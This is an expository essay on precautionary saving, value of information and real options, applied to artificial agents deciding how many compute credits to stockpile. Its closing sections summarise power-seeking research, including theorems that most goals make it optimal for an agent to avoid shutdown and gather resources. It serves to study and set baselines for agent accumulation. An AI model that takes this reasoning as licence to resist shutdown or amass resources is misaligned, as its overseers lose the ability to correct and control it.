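An impatient household still saves when its reserve is small, because a bad year would force it to cut its spending severely. When the reserve is large, uncertain income pays for only a small part of future spending, so the uncertainty hardly matters and the household spends the reserve down. The *buffer-stock target* is the level in between where the wish to spend now balances the wish to insure. The household rebuilds its reserve if a bad year pushes it below the target and spends the excess if a windfall lifts it above.

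This household never spends its last dollar or borrows, because it might then receive no income and have nothing to consume. With *ρ* above 1, the utility of consuming nothing is minus infinity, so even a tiny chance of it makes the household keep some money in reserve.

Carroll simulated a population of such households with *ρ* = 2 and both the interest rate and the discount rate at 4%. Their average wealth was 0.43 of a year's income, or about five months' worth. When he lowered income growth to 2%, the average rose to 0.52, and with no growth it rose to 2.26 years' worth, about five times the original level. The risk was the same in all three cases. Growth reduces saving because households that expect a higher income want to spend some of it today.

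Households also hold much less when they can borrow. In another version of the model, income never falls below half its usual level, and households that can't borrow hold 0.28 of a year's income on average. If they can borrow up to 0.3 of a year's income at 15% interest, they hold 0.11. If they can borrow the same amount at the ordinary rate, the average falls to −0.03, so the typical household is slightly in debt. A credit line at the ordinary rate therefore replaces owned wealth almost one for one. An agent with an overdraft, or with a standing right to request more credits, should also hold less of its own, and an observer who overlooks this will set the baseline too high.

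Future income that an agent can't be sure of should reduce its reserve only a little. Carroll's simulated households don't count on much of their future income. When they learn that it will grow by 2% a year instead of 3%, they change their spending as if they discounted future income at 39% a year, though the interest rate is only 4%.

Carroll reports that in a 1995 survey of American households headed by people aged 25 to 50, median wealth excluding housing was 0.29 of a year's income, which is close to what the model predicts for impatient savers. The mean was 1.02, so some households held far more than the model predicts.

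### The conditions for a finite target

Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, work out how impatient an agent has to be to have a target. They start from a quantity they call the *absolute patience factor*,

Þ = (*Rβ*)^(1/*ρ*).

*R* is the factor by which savings grow in one period (1.04 at 4% interest), and *β* is the discount factor. Þ, the Old English letter thorn, is the factor by which the agent's consumption would grow each period if there were no risk. The agent's normal income, or *permanent income*, grows by a factor *G* on average. *Growth impatience* holds if

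Þ/*G* < 1,

which means that without risk, consumption would grow more slowly than income.

Permanent income can also suffer lasting shocks, such as a demotion. Carroll and Shanker represent them by multiplying it each period by a random number *ψ* that averages 1. *Strong growth impatience* takes these shocks into account:

(Þ/*G*) × E[1/*ψ*] < 1.

This condition is harder to satisfy, because the average of 1/*ψ* is above 1 whenever *ψ* varies. If the condition holds, the agent has a target for its resources, measured as a multiple of permanent income. It expects the multiple to rise when it is below the target and fall when it is above.

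The proof also needs two background conditions to ensure that the agent has a sensible plan. The first is that consuming exactly one's permanent income forever must have a finite value. The second concerns the return on savings and almost never matters for households. In Carroll and Shanker's illustration, it would add a further restriction only if savings lost more than 90% of their value every year, though credits that mostly expire between jobs could come close to that.

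With typical values for American households, Þ/*G* is 0.970 and the stronger version is 0.980, so both conditions hold. When Carroll and Shanker quadruple the variance of the lasting shocks, the stronger figure rises to about 1.01 and the individual target disappears. This happens because the target is measured in years of permanent income, so a household whose permanent income halves has twice as many years' income in the bank without having saved anything. Greater caution is not the cause, since the extra risk hardly affects households at high levels of wealth.

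Ordinary growth impatience still holds in this case, and it guarantees what Carroll and Shanker call a pseudo-target. A household's total resources grow more slowly than average income when they are above the pseudo-target, and faster when they are below it. A population of such households can keep its wealth in proportion to its income even though no single household has a target. Similarly, in a fleet of artificial agents, the ratio of each agent's stock to its own allowance might climb while the fleet's total stock stays in proportion to its total allowance.

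These results involve so many kinds of patience that Carroll and Shanker ask economists to say which kind they mean whenever they use the word.

### One target, worked out

Economists usually have to find buffer-stock targets by computer. Carroll and Toche obtain an exact formula by reducing all risk to a single event. A worker's income grows by a factor Γ each period for as long as the job lasts, but each period there is a chance *q* that the income stops forever. They suggest that the model could also describe a country that depends on exporting one commodity. The target *m* counts the worker's savings and current income together, as a multiple of current income:

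*m* = 1 + *R* / (Γ + *R* × *κ* × Π − *R*),

where *κ* = 1 − Þ/*R* and Π = [1 + ((Γ/Þ)^*ρ* − 1)/*q*]^(1/*ρ*).

Here *κ* is the share of their remaining wealth that workers consume each period once the income has stopped. Π is what a worker at the target consumes per period while the income continues, divided by what they consume in the first period without it.

*The Tractable Buffer Stock Model*, from the modelling software project Econ-ARK, gives example values. A period is one quarter, *R* is 1.01, *β* is 0.975 and *ρ* is 2.5. The chance of losing the income is 0.625% a quarter, so a career lasts 160 quarters on average, and income grows by about 0.88% a quarter until it is lost. With these values, Þ = 0.994, *κ* = 0.016 and Π = 2.19, and the target is 30.6 quarters of income, or more than seven and a half years' worth.

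In the same circumstances, an artificial agent with an allowance of 50 credits a period would aim for a reserve of about 1,530 credits. If the allowance stopped, that reserve would have to last forever, so the agent would still have to cut its use by more than half. The reserve is therefore less excessive than it seems next to the 75 credits that were best for a single job.

The effect of changing the risk depends on what else changes with it.

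| Chance of losing the income each quarter | Target if growth stays at 0.88% | Target if growth rises or falls with the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3125% | 23.9 quarters | 28.3 quarters |
| 0.625% | 30.6 quarters | 30.6 quarters |
| 1.25% | 38.4 quarters | 28.5 quarters |

In the middle column, a higher risk also lowers the worker's expected income, and the target rises steadily. To isolate the effect of risk, Carroll and Toche let income grow faster for workers who keep their jobs when the risk is higher, which leaves expected income unchanged. In the last column, which follows their rule, the target is lower at twice the original risk than at the original risk, because faster income growth makes workers more impatient, and this outweighs their greater need for insurance.

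Carroll and Toche acknowledge that this can happen, and add that workers may save a larger share of their income even when the target falls. Even so, an experimenter who makes an agent's supply less reliable, but compensates with a larger allowance while the supply lasts, can't assume that a sensible agent will aim for a larger reserve.

For logarithmic utility, the limiting case *ρ* = 1, the formula is close to

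*m* ≈ 1 + 1 / [(*g* − *r*) + *θ*(1 + (*g* + *θ* − *r*)/*q*)],

where *g*, *r* and *θ* are the rates of income growth, interest and discounting. Faster growth or heavier discounting lowers the target, while a higher interest rate or a greater risk raises it. With Econ-ARK's other values the target is then 9.2 quarters.

### When nothing stops the accumulation

An agent that is too patient for growth impatience to hold may accumulate forever, and be right to do so given its preferences. Suppose an agent has 1,000 units of money, no other income, and faces no uncertainty. Its money earns 4% a year, *ρ* is 2, and its discount factor is 0.99. Þ is then about 1.015, and the best plan is to spend 2.4% of its wealth every year. In the first year it spends 24 and keeps 976, which grows to 1,015. At this rate, its wealth doubles about every 48 years.

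The agent saves because it gets more from its money by waiting. None of the saving is precautionary, since there is nothing to insure against. Endless accumulation therefore doesn't prove that an agent is irrational or values money for its own sake.

An even more patient agent may have no reasonable plan. If Þ is also at least as large as *R*, *return impatience* fails too. Carroll and Toche call such consumers "pathologically patient", because they would hoard any extra resources to spend still more in the distant future. Carroll and Shanker show that when both kinds of impatience fail, the agent's best present consumption either shrinks to zero or grows without bound as its planning horizon is extended without limit, which leaves no baseline to compare its behavior with.

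Computing credits usually don't earn interest, so an agent that stocks them is less likely to be in this position. With *R* = 1, Þ equals *β*^(1/*ρ*), which is below 1 if the agent discounts the future at all. An agent with a steady allowance then satisfies growth impatience, and storage costs make it more impatient. But a designer may well count every period equally, which sets *β* to 1. Þ is then also 1, so the condition narrowly fails and the theorems no longer guarantee a finite target.

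*R* may be well above 1 for resources that produce more resources, such as money that an agent can invest or computing power that it can rent out. The agent's owner may then object to its growing stock even though the agent is following its instructions perfectly. If the owner wants results soon and the agent has a discount factor of 0.99, the problem is that the discount factor is too high.

### Learning how long good times last

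Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics*, study savers who, unlike those discussed so far, must learn the odds they face. Their economy alternates between expansions and recessions, and the savers don't know how long either tends to last. The economy may be unstable, with a 20% chance each month that an expansion ends and a 30% chance that a recession does, or stable, with chances of 1.45% and 9.7%. An average expansion therefore lasts five months in the unstable economy and nearly six years in the stable one.

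Ma and Zhang estimated the stable version of the economy from American recessions since 1947, and it is the true version in their simulations. The savers start unsure which version is true and update their beliefs by *Bayes' rule*, which shifts probability toward the version that made what happened in the latest month more likely. A saver who starts with even odds and sees a year of uninterrupted expansion becomes about 92% confident that the economy is stable.

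Until then the savers worry that good times will end soon, so in the first month they consume 12.4% or 17.2% less than people who know the truth, depending on how likely they initially think the unstable economy is. The gap narrows as they learn. Later it reverses, because their early caution has left them with enough wealth to consume more than the people who knew the truth all along. Their savings still remain higher, and their consumption eventually fluctuates less.

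Ignorance can make some people save less. In a recession, poor savers who are still learning consume slightly more than informed ones because they think a recovery may be close.

The size of these effects depends on the assumption that in a recession the lasting part of income falls below 1% of its level in an expansion, which is much worse than most households ever experience. Ma and Zhang also simulate only savers who at first think the economy may be less stable than it is. Savers who at first overestimated how long expansions last would presumably begin by holding too little.

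Because of the reversal, judging an agent by its current stock can still mislead. Two agents can have the same beliefs, prospects and preferences today and rationally hold different stocks because one of them used to know less. An observer who starts watching after the learning is over will see an agent that understands its situation but has more than a well-informed agent would have gathered. The agent's next actions are better evidence, because if its stock is above the target for its present beliefs, it should be drawing the stock down.

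### From households to agents that do tasks

Some of this theory carries over poorly to artificial agents. The drawback of a large reserve for a household is that it gives up consumption it would have enjoyed. For an agent that does tasks, what counts as consumption is often unclear. It might use its credits now to check its work more thoroughly, or return them to a pool that other users share. If neither use advances its objective, the left side of the two-period condition is zero, and the agent should keep every credit that has any chance of being useful later, just as when early credits are free.

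Most of these models also have no final period, or a distant one. In Carroll's model, households follow nearly the same rule every year until about ten years before the end of life, and they spend everything in the final year. A constant target therefore suits an agent that will run thousands of jobs, but not one that will shut down after ten.

The formula needs someone's risk attitude, *ρ*, and the choice of whose to use can affect the target more than the size of the risk does. With the other parameters at Econ-ARK's values, Carroll and Toche's target is 9.2 quarters of income when *ρ* is 1, 30.6 when it is 2.5 and 52 when it is 5. Doubling the risk with *ρ* at 2.5 only raises the target from 30.6 to 38.4. Prudence doesn't explain all of the effect of *ρ*, which also determines how willing the agent is to shift consumption between periods. For households, Carroll and Toche cite estimates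 of *ρ* well above 1 and evidence that 5 or more is not implausible.

An owner with a thousand agents has little reason to be so cautious about any one of them, since some agents' gains will mostly offset others' losses. The agent may be more cautious than its owner. Carroll and Toche cite an argument that senior managers avoid risks that shareholders would accept, because bad results damage the managers' own careers. Developers who train an agent on its own success rate may create a similar gap in caution between the agent and its owner.

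Finally, the theory assumes that the value of one more credit changes smoothly, which is often untrue of tasks. Kimball starts from a more general result by Rothschild and Stiglitz (1971) about any choice made before an uncertain quantity is known. They show that more uncertainty raises the best choice if the marginal payoff from raising it is convex in the uncertain quantity. In the credit example, one more early credit saves 4 if the need is larger than the stock and nothing if it isn't. This saving is a step function of the need, so it is neither convex nor concave. That is why a wider range of needs raised the best stock when late credits cost 4 and lowered it when they cost 1.25. The value of one more credit changes even less smoothly in all-or-nothing jobs.

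An agent can have reason to save as a household does even without a household's utility function. Carroll and Toche note that a firm with a risk-neutral manager may build up a reserve if borrowing becomes more expensive as its cash runs down. Suppose, similarly, that the price of late credits starts near zero and rises steadily with each credit the agent is missing. An extra early credit then saves nothing if the need is below the stock, and an amount that rises linearly with the shortfall if the need is above it. This saving is convex in the need, so more uncertainty about the need can never lower the best stock, even for an agent that is indifferent to risk.

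## Whether to buy now, wait, or find out first

The agents considered so far had to choose a stock knowing only the odds. Many agents can also find out what the job requires, by reading it, asking about it or testing part of it, or delay some of the purchase until they know more. Either can substitute for stock. At a late price of 4, an observer who ignores these options will set the baseline too high, and an agent that overstocks because it never looked at the job will seem to be hedging sensibly.

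### What it is worth to know the need

The *value of information* is the gain in expected payoff from learning something before deciding. In the credit example, learning the exact need *D* is worth

min E[cost(*s*, *D*)] − E[min cost(*s*, *D*)],

where each minimum is taken over the stock *s*. In the left-hand term the agent picks one stock to face every possible need. By the newsvendor rule that stock is 75, and the average bill is 87.5. In the right-hand term the agent sees the need before it picks, so it buys exactly what the job takes and pays 50 on average. Knowing the need is therefore worth 37.5.

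If the agent can read the job for a fee of 5, it should. It then pays 55 on average, including the fee, and holds an average of 50 credits instead of 75. If reading the job costs 40, the agent should buy 75 credits without looking.

Partial information is worth less. Suppose a report reveals only whether the need is above or below 50. The agent should buy 37.5 credits if the need is below 50 and 87.5 if it is above 50, which gives it a 75% chance of having enough either way. Its average bill falls to 68.75 and its average stock falls from 75 to 62.5. The report is therefore worth 18.75, half as much as knowing the need exactly. A report that places the need in one of four equal bands is worth 28.1 and lowers the average stock to 56.

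Errors quickly make a report less valuable. If the report on the two halves is right only three times in four, the agent should buy 50 credits when it points to the lower half and 83 when it points to the upper half. The average bill is then 83.3, so the report is worth only 4.2, less than a quarter of what a reliable one is worth.

Information reduces the stock only when the agent was holding extra because it didn't know what it would need. At a late price of 1.25, information increases the stock. An agent that knows only the odds should buy 20 credits early, but one that knows the need should buy all of it early, or 50 credits on average.

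A stockpile can also substitute for information. An agent that already has 100 credits and can't resell them gains nothing by reading the job, because nothing it learns could change what it does. An observer can therefore learn something from the order of events. An agent that buys 100 credits and then reads a job it could have read for free beforehand has wasted money, even if the job turns out to take 95.

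Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested whether a small language model, Qwen3-8B, weighs the benefit of gathering information against the penalty for doing so. In their simplest task, one of three boxes holds a prize, and the model can guess at once or check boxes first, though each check shrinks the prize by a known factor. The model followed the best policy in 23% of 100 games when the prompt omitted the odds for each box, and in 94% when the prompt included them. The first figure is low partly because the best policy depends on the odds. The model also needed step-by-step thinking. With that switched off, it followed the best policy in only 20% of games even when given the odds. The gains were much smaller in more realistic tasks. When the model could look up facts before answering a question, giving it an estimate of its chance of answering correctly without looking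 anything up raised its average score from 0.283 to 0.293. In a task with data files of unknown format, a model they trained by reinforcement learning always tested the format before running its code, however large the penalty for testing. When they also gave it the likely formats during training, its testing varied with the penalty, and its score rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

### Waiting when a purchase can't be undone

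Sometimes the agent can get information just by waiting. Economists call the right, without the obligation, to make a commitment later a *real option*, by analogy with an option to buy a share. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, delay can be worthwhile when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and the decision-maker can learn something by waiting.

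Kenneth Arrow, who had worked on inventories at RAND, published the basic model with Anthony Fisher in 1974, and Henry published a similar one the same year. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, describe a planner who can develop a piece of wild land now or in a later period. Development is permanent. The future benefits of preserving the land are uncertain, because a plant growing there might turn out to be valuable, but the planner will know them before the later period. Let *X* be the future benefit if the land is still wild and *Y* the future benefit if someone has developed it. The *quasi-option value* of leaving it wild for now is

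E[max(*X*, *Y*)] − max(E[*X*], E[*Y*]).

A planner who will learn the benefits can choose the better use in each case, which gives the left-hand term. Without that information, the planner must choose the use that is better on average, which gives the right-hand term. The difference is never negative, and it is positive whenever the information could change the choice, whether or not the planner is risk-averse.

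Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the size of the effect with a wild relative of corn from the mountains of western Mexico. In their partly hypothetical calculation, the expected future benefits are $3.1 billion from developing its habitat and $0.8 billion from preserving it. The quasi-option value is still $0.33 billion, so the planner should wait unless the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

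The same reasoning applies to the agent that is equally likely to get a heavy job needing 100 credits or a clerical job needing none. Suppose it can buy credits at a price of 1 now, at 4 during the job, or at some price in between once its owner announces which job is coming.

| Intermediate price | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bill if it buys 100 now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average bill if it waits and hears the news | 40 | 75 | 125 |
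| Average bill if it waits but hears no news | 80 | 150 | 200 |
| Quasi-option value | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| Value of information | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Dixit–Pindyck option value | 60 | 25 | 0 |

The agent can decide when to buy by using the quasi-option value, which is the difference between the two bills for waiting. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the rule that an investor should commit only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. At an intermediate price of 1.5, waiting without news would cost the agent 50 more than buying now, but the news is worth 75, so the agent should wait and hold nothing. At 2.5, waiting without news would cost 100 more, so the agent should buy all 100 credits now even though news is coming.

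### Three measures of what waiting is worth

The value of information is how much better the best plan is with news than without it. The quasi-option value is the same difference for an agent that waits. Fisher and Hanemann show that the quasi-option value is therefore at least as large. The two are equal if an agent without news would wait anyway. If it would do better by committing now, the value of information is smaller, because the plan with news is compared with committing now, which is better than waiting without news. At an intermediate price of 2.5, the agent should buy now with or without the news, so the value of information is zero, but the quasi-option value is still 75.

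This result holds for an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some of the conclusions change when the agent can also choose an amount in between.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book on investment (1994) uses a different comparison. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, writes it as the value of the best plan when the investor can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when the investor must commit now or never. In the credit example, an agent that never buys in advance pays 200 on average, so its best now-or-never plan is to buy 100 credits now. At an intermediate price of 1.5, waiting for the news saves 25 compared with buying now. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the simpler guide to action because the agent should wait whenever it is positive.

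Dixit and Pindyck give the example of a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now, and from next year it will sell for either 300 or 100 forever, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now has an expected net present value of 600. Committing now to build next year is worth 545, and waiting to see the price and building only if it rises is worth 773. The investor should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the gain from waiting over building now, which is 773 − 600 = 173. The quasi-option value is the gain from waiting over committing now to build next year, which is about 227.

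*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) argues that Hanemann was wrong about the bound, because the Dixit–Pindyck value can be larger than the quasi-option value. In the table, for example, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 60 and the quasi-option value is 40 when the intermediate price is 0.8. But the paper equates the Dixit–Pindyck value with the value of information, and the two differ at this price. Credits are about to get cheaper, so the agent would save 20 by waiting even if it learned nothing. Only the other 40 comes from the news, and that equals the quasi-option value, so the bound holds.

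Someone computing a baseline doesn't have to choose among these measures. In an earlier paper, *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) agree with a critic that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured decision analysis, not an input to it. If the model of the agent's situation includes the news and the later chance to buy, the best stock already allows for both. Adjusting that stock for option value would count the value twice.

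### Irreversible spending and irreversible shortage

Writers on real options usually discuss commitments that use up resources, so their advice to wait can sound like advice to hold less. Holding less is right if the agent can't undo its spending but can still buy later. Suppose needs are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the agent will learn its exact need while credits still cost 1.5. This effectively lowers the late price from 4 to 1.5. The critical fractile falls to 1 − 1/1.5, or one third, so the agent should buy 33 credits now instead of 75. Its average bill falls from 87.5 to 66.7.

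But a smaller stock makes sense only if the agent can rely on buying more later. If the supplier refuses one request in ten, and each credit the agent then lacks costs it 40, a missing credit costs 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.35 on average. The best stock is then 81, so a 10% chance of refusal more than cancels the reduction. An observer who knows the supplier's prices but not how often it refuses requests will think this agent is hoarding.

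If the agent can undo a purchase, it should stock more. When it can resell leftover credits at 0.5 each, a leftover costs it only 0.5, so the fractile rises to 3/3.5 and the best stock rises to 86. If it can also buy more credits at 1.5 each once it knows its need, the best stock is 50.

When a shortage is permanent, an agent keeps its options open by holding stock. Suppose the agent can't buy credits after today, and finishing the heavy job earns 150. Buying 100 credits costs 100 but brings in only 75 on average, because the heavy job comes half the time, so the agent should buy none. Now suppose the owner will announce the job in advance, and the agent can then resell its credits at 0.6 each. Buying 100 credits now brings in an average of 75 from the heavy job and 30 from resale, for an expected profit of 5. Learning the job before deciding whether to resell therefore raises the best stock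 from 0 to 100.

Many decisions involve both kinds of irreversibility. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, and the climate can't be either if warming goes too far. Waiting for better science keeps the money available but lets the warming continue. An agent that doesn't yet know its goal can face the same conflict if some of the resources it could gather now will be gone by the time it finds out.

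### A general test of direction

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a test for whether expected news should raise or lower a present choice. One source of information is more informative than another if every decision maker does at least as well with it. The test depends on how the marginal value of the present choice, such as the value of one more early credit, varies with what the agent will believe after the news. More informative news spreads those possible beliefs further apart. This raises the average marginal value if it is a convex function of the beliefs, so the agent should choose more now, and lowers it if the function is concave, so the agent should choose less.

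In the credit example, let *p* be the probability, after the news, that the job takes more than the agent's stock. If the agent can then buy at 1.5, one more early credit is worth

min(4*p*, 1.5).

It saves the late price of 4 with probability *p*, but it never saves more than 1.5, because an agent expecting to run short would buy at the intermediate price. This function rises in a straight line and then goes flat, which makes it concave, so better news lowers the stock. If the agent can instead resell at 0.5 after the news, one more credit is worth

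max(4*p*, 0.5),

because the agent will sell it if it probably won't need it. This function is flat and then rises, which makes it convex, so better news raises the stock.

With both possibilities, the function is flat at each end and rises in the middle, so it is neither convex nor concave. Epstein shows that in such cases some kinds of news raise the best choice and others lower it. The direction also depends on prices. Exact news lowers the stock from 75 to 50 when the agent can buy at 1.5 and resell at 0.5, but raises it to 95 when the agent can buy at 3 and resell at 0.9.

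Epstein proves that the prospect of better information always counts against a completely irreversible choice. In a less extreme case, a planner who can pave farmland but can't turn roads back into fields should keep more farmland when better information is coming. But he finds no general rule for whether a consumer should save more or less, even though spending money is irreversible. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, argue that better information favors keeping options open in more cases than economists have generally recognized.

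### When the agent must act to learn

All of this assumes that the information will come whatever the agent does, which Fisher and Hanemann call *independent learning*. With *dependent learning*, the agent learns only by making part of the commitment, as an oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether a field is worth developing. The agent then learns nothing by waiting, which strengthens the case for committing at least a little. Fisher and Hanemann add that how much to commit depends on how quickly the information comes. If a single well reveals everything, the company has no reason to drill a second one just to learn.

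Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, assume that a larger commitment makes learning more likely. They call the gain from being able to learn this way the *testing value*. They find that it often leads to partial development, whereas waiting for outside news leads to full development or none.

An agent can also spend credits on trial runs before it stocks up for the job. Suppose each test credit raises its chance of learning the exact need by 5 percentage points. Knowing the need is worth 37.5 credits, so each test credit is worth 5% of that, or 1.875 credits. The agent should spend 20 credits on tests and then buy exactly what the job takes, for an average total of 70. If each test credit adds only 2 percentage points, it is worth 0.75 credits, which is less than it costs, and the agent shouldn't test at all. An observer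 has to know what the early credits were for, because 20 credits spent on tests paid for information and are not a reserve against a large job.

### Expected news and a cautious agent

Expected learning also affects how much a risk-averse agent should save, even when it can adjust freely later. Suppose an agent has 350 credits to use over three periods and must meet an unavoidable need in the last one. The distribution of the need (*σ* = 20) and the agent's exponential utility (*a* = 0.1) are the same as in the earlier two-period example. If the need were certain to be 50, the agent would use 100 credits in each period.

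If the agent learns the need only in the last period, it should use 93.3 credits in the first, saving 6.7 as a precaution. If it will learn the need at the start of the second period, it should save only 3.3, because it can then spread the loss from a large need over two periods instead of one. In general, the first-period precaution is *aσ*²/6 with late news and *aσ*²/12 with early news, so an agent whose owner promises an early report should halve its precautionary saving before the report arrives.

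Not every cautious agent should respond this way. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, ask whether society should use less of a possibly harmful substance today because scientists will soon know more about it. In their model, people enjoy consuming the substance in two periods, in amounts *c*₁ and *c*₂. The damage comes in the second period and is proportional to *δc*₁ + *c*₂, where *δ* is the fraction of the earlier consumption that is still toxic. Between the periods, people learn something about the size of the damage and can adjust *c*₂. Taking precaution means consuming less in the first period.

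Better information has two opposite effects in this model. People will make better choices later, which makes them better off on average and gives them less reason to hold back now. The size of this effect depends on *A*, their absolute risk aversion in the second period. But their later consumption will also depend on what they learn, which makes it less predictable today, and prudent people prepare for that by consuming less now. The size of this second effect depends on *P*, their absolute prudence. Better information increases precaution only if

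*P* ≥ 2*A*.

The condition is stricter than ordinary prudence, which requires only that *P* be positive. With constant relative risk aversion *ρ*, *P* is (*ρ* + 1)/*x* and *A* is *ρ*/*x*, so the condition holds only if *ρ* is at most 1. When *ρ* is 1 (logarithmic utility), the two effects cancel and better information leaves precaution unchanged. With exponential utility, *P* equals *A*, so better information reduces precaution, as it did for the agent with 350 credits. Better information also reduces precaution when *ρ* is 2 or 2.5, the values in the household models of Carroll and Econ-ARK.

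The condition is sufficient for utility functions whose risk tolerance, 1/*A*, is linear in consumption, which include all those just mentioned. It is also sufficient if the risk is small or the damage can take only two values. Gollier and colleagues prove that for any other utility function, some combinations of risks and information increase precaution and others reduce it, so no rule covers every risk.

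They then add irreversibility by ruling out negative consumption in the second period, so that people can't remove the substance faster than it decays. Under the conditions above, better information still increases precaution. In a simulation with *ρ* = 0.5, people who expect no information consume 10 units in the first period. People who expect a report that favors the true state with probability 0.7 consume 4 units if they can remove the substance later and fewer than 2 if they can't. With *ρ* = 2, the two forces work against each other. As the expected report becomes more accurate, first-period consumption falls over part of the range of accuracy and rises over another.

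## How much to prepare when the goal itself is unknown

The agents considered so far knew their goals, even when they didn't know what achieving them would require. An agent may also have to prepare before it learns its goal.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, has described an extreme case. An agent will one day learn, from an astronomical event it can't influence, whether it should like or dislike paperclips, and the two are equally likely. For now it has no reason to make a paperclip, since the expected gain under one goal cancels the expected loss under the other, but it has a reason to gather resources. If making or destroying a paperclip costs one credit, an agent with 100 credits can score 100 under either goal, and one with 200 can score 200.

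This agent is still partial to paperclips. It would be eager for a job that sets the world's output of paperclips but indifferent to the same job for staples. To remove the partiality, Armstrong has the agent consider a great many possible goals, each exactly as probable as its opposite. For now, the agent then wants only the means to pursue whatever goal it gets. He suggests using this agent as a benchmark for how much other agents accumulate.

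It is a poor baseline for a rational hedger, though, because pairing each goal with its opposite also cancels the losses from waste: if wasting a credit is a loss under one goal, it is a gain under the opposite goal. The agent therefore minds waste only when it leaves less to use later, and it has no basis for deciding when it has enough. Finding a sensible stock requires a measure of how well prepared the agent is and a penalty to weigh against it.

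### A measure of readiness

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, provide such a measure. They work with Markov decision processes and treat each possible goal as a reward function *R*, which assigns a reward to every state. Let *V*\*(*s*, *γ*) be the highest discounted total of rewards that the agent can attain from state *s* under that goal, with discount factor *γ*. Given a probability distribution over goals, they define

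POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)],

where E averages over the goals. They subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in state *s* and can't change that. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step. POWER is therefore the reward per step that an agent can expect from the next step on, if it learns its goal at once and then acts optimally.

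Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either gets the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3. If it can visit the second state but has to return to the first after every visit, its POWER is only 0.585 at a discount factor of 0.95, because it can collect the second state's reward at most every other step.

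An agent that can choose freely among *n* such states gets the best of *n* draws, which averages *n*/(*n* + 1). This average is 0.909 for ten states and 0.990 for a hundred, so the other ninety states add only about 0.08.

Options that the agent can easily recover also add little. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − *γ*. At a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that can pick up a tool or put it down in one step gains at most 0.05 in POWER by already holding it. For the same reason, the agent should stockpile fewer credits when they are cheap to buy late.

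POWER can also overstate what an agent can do. Anyone buying a lottery ticket could choose the winning one, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, which replaces the optimal policy with the best policy that the agent knows how to find. If an agent could settle in any of five states but knows how to reach only three, its POWER is 3/4 under the second version instead of 5/6. A baseline should use the second version, since an agent has no reason to spend resources on options that it can't find when it needs them.

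### What the power-seeking theorems count

In their main theorems, the agent knows its goal but an observer does not. The observer predicts what the agent will do by counting goals.

Suppose an agent can go left, to a single state where it must stay, or right, where it can choose between two states to stay in. One of the three states has a reward of 1 and the other two have none. There are three ways to assign the rewards, and in two of them the agent should go right.

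Turner and colleagues generalize this by taking any reward function and permuting it, which means reassigning the same rewards to different states in every possible way. They say that "most" goals favor going right if right is strictly better under at least as many permutations as left is. This always holds if two conditions are met. First, the futures on the right must contain a copy of the futures on the left, meaning that the agent could do everything on the right that it could do on the left, apart from the names of the states. Second, the agent must have no way to reach the states on either side except by choosing that side.

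This version of the theorem holds for every discount factor, but few environments have such exact symmetry. Another version compares only the patterns that the agent can settle into in the long run. Many more environments meet its conditions, but it applies only to agents that maximize their long-run average reward. An agent that has been shut down can only stay shut down, while a running agent can usually settle into many different patterns, so most goals make it optimal for such an agent to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions over states would make it optimal to avoid immediately being caught by a ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

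These results show which way an agent should lean, but not how much it should prepare. In the example with three states, two permutations out of three favor going right whether the good state is worth 1 or 0.001, so the count can't show how much the agent should pay to go right. The count also handles penalties for holding credits badly. If holding credits lowers the agent's reward, permuting the rewards moves that penalty to other states, so the count includes many goals under which holding credits carries no penalty or even raises the reward. Turner and colleagues prove nothing about how many resources an agent will gather, and only conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate them at the expense of other agents.

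The move that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one example, an agent can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or northeast, to one with a POWER of 2/3. If it goes north, it can still reach everywhere the northeast route leads, but it takes longer. When rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, going north is optimal only a third of the time.

### Which set of options is larger

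*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes fewer assumptions. Its agents maximize expected utility over a finite sequence of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. The observer knows almost nothing about their goals. The distribution of utility functions must be symmetric across outcomes, give some probability to every range of functions, and give zero probability to complete indifference.

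At each point the agent can choose from a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over the outcomes. One position gives more power than another if its set of lotteries is larger, and the paper discusses four meanings of "larger".

| What the more powerful position offers | What an agent with an unknown goal will do |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the other offers, and more | Choose it more often than not |
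| A set that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Almost certainly choose it |
| A relabeled copy of the other's set, and more | Choose it at least half the time |
| A set that extends beyond a relabeled copy in every direction | Choose it more often than not |

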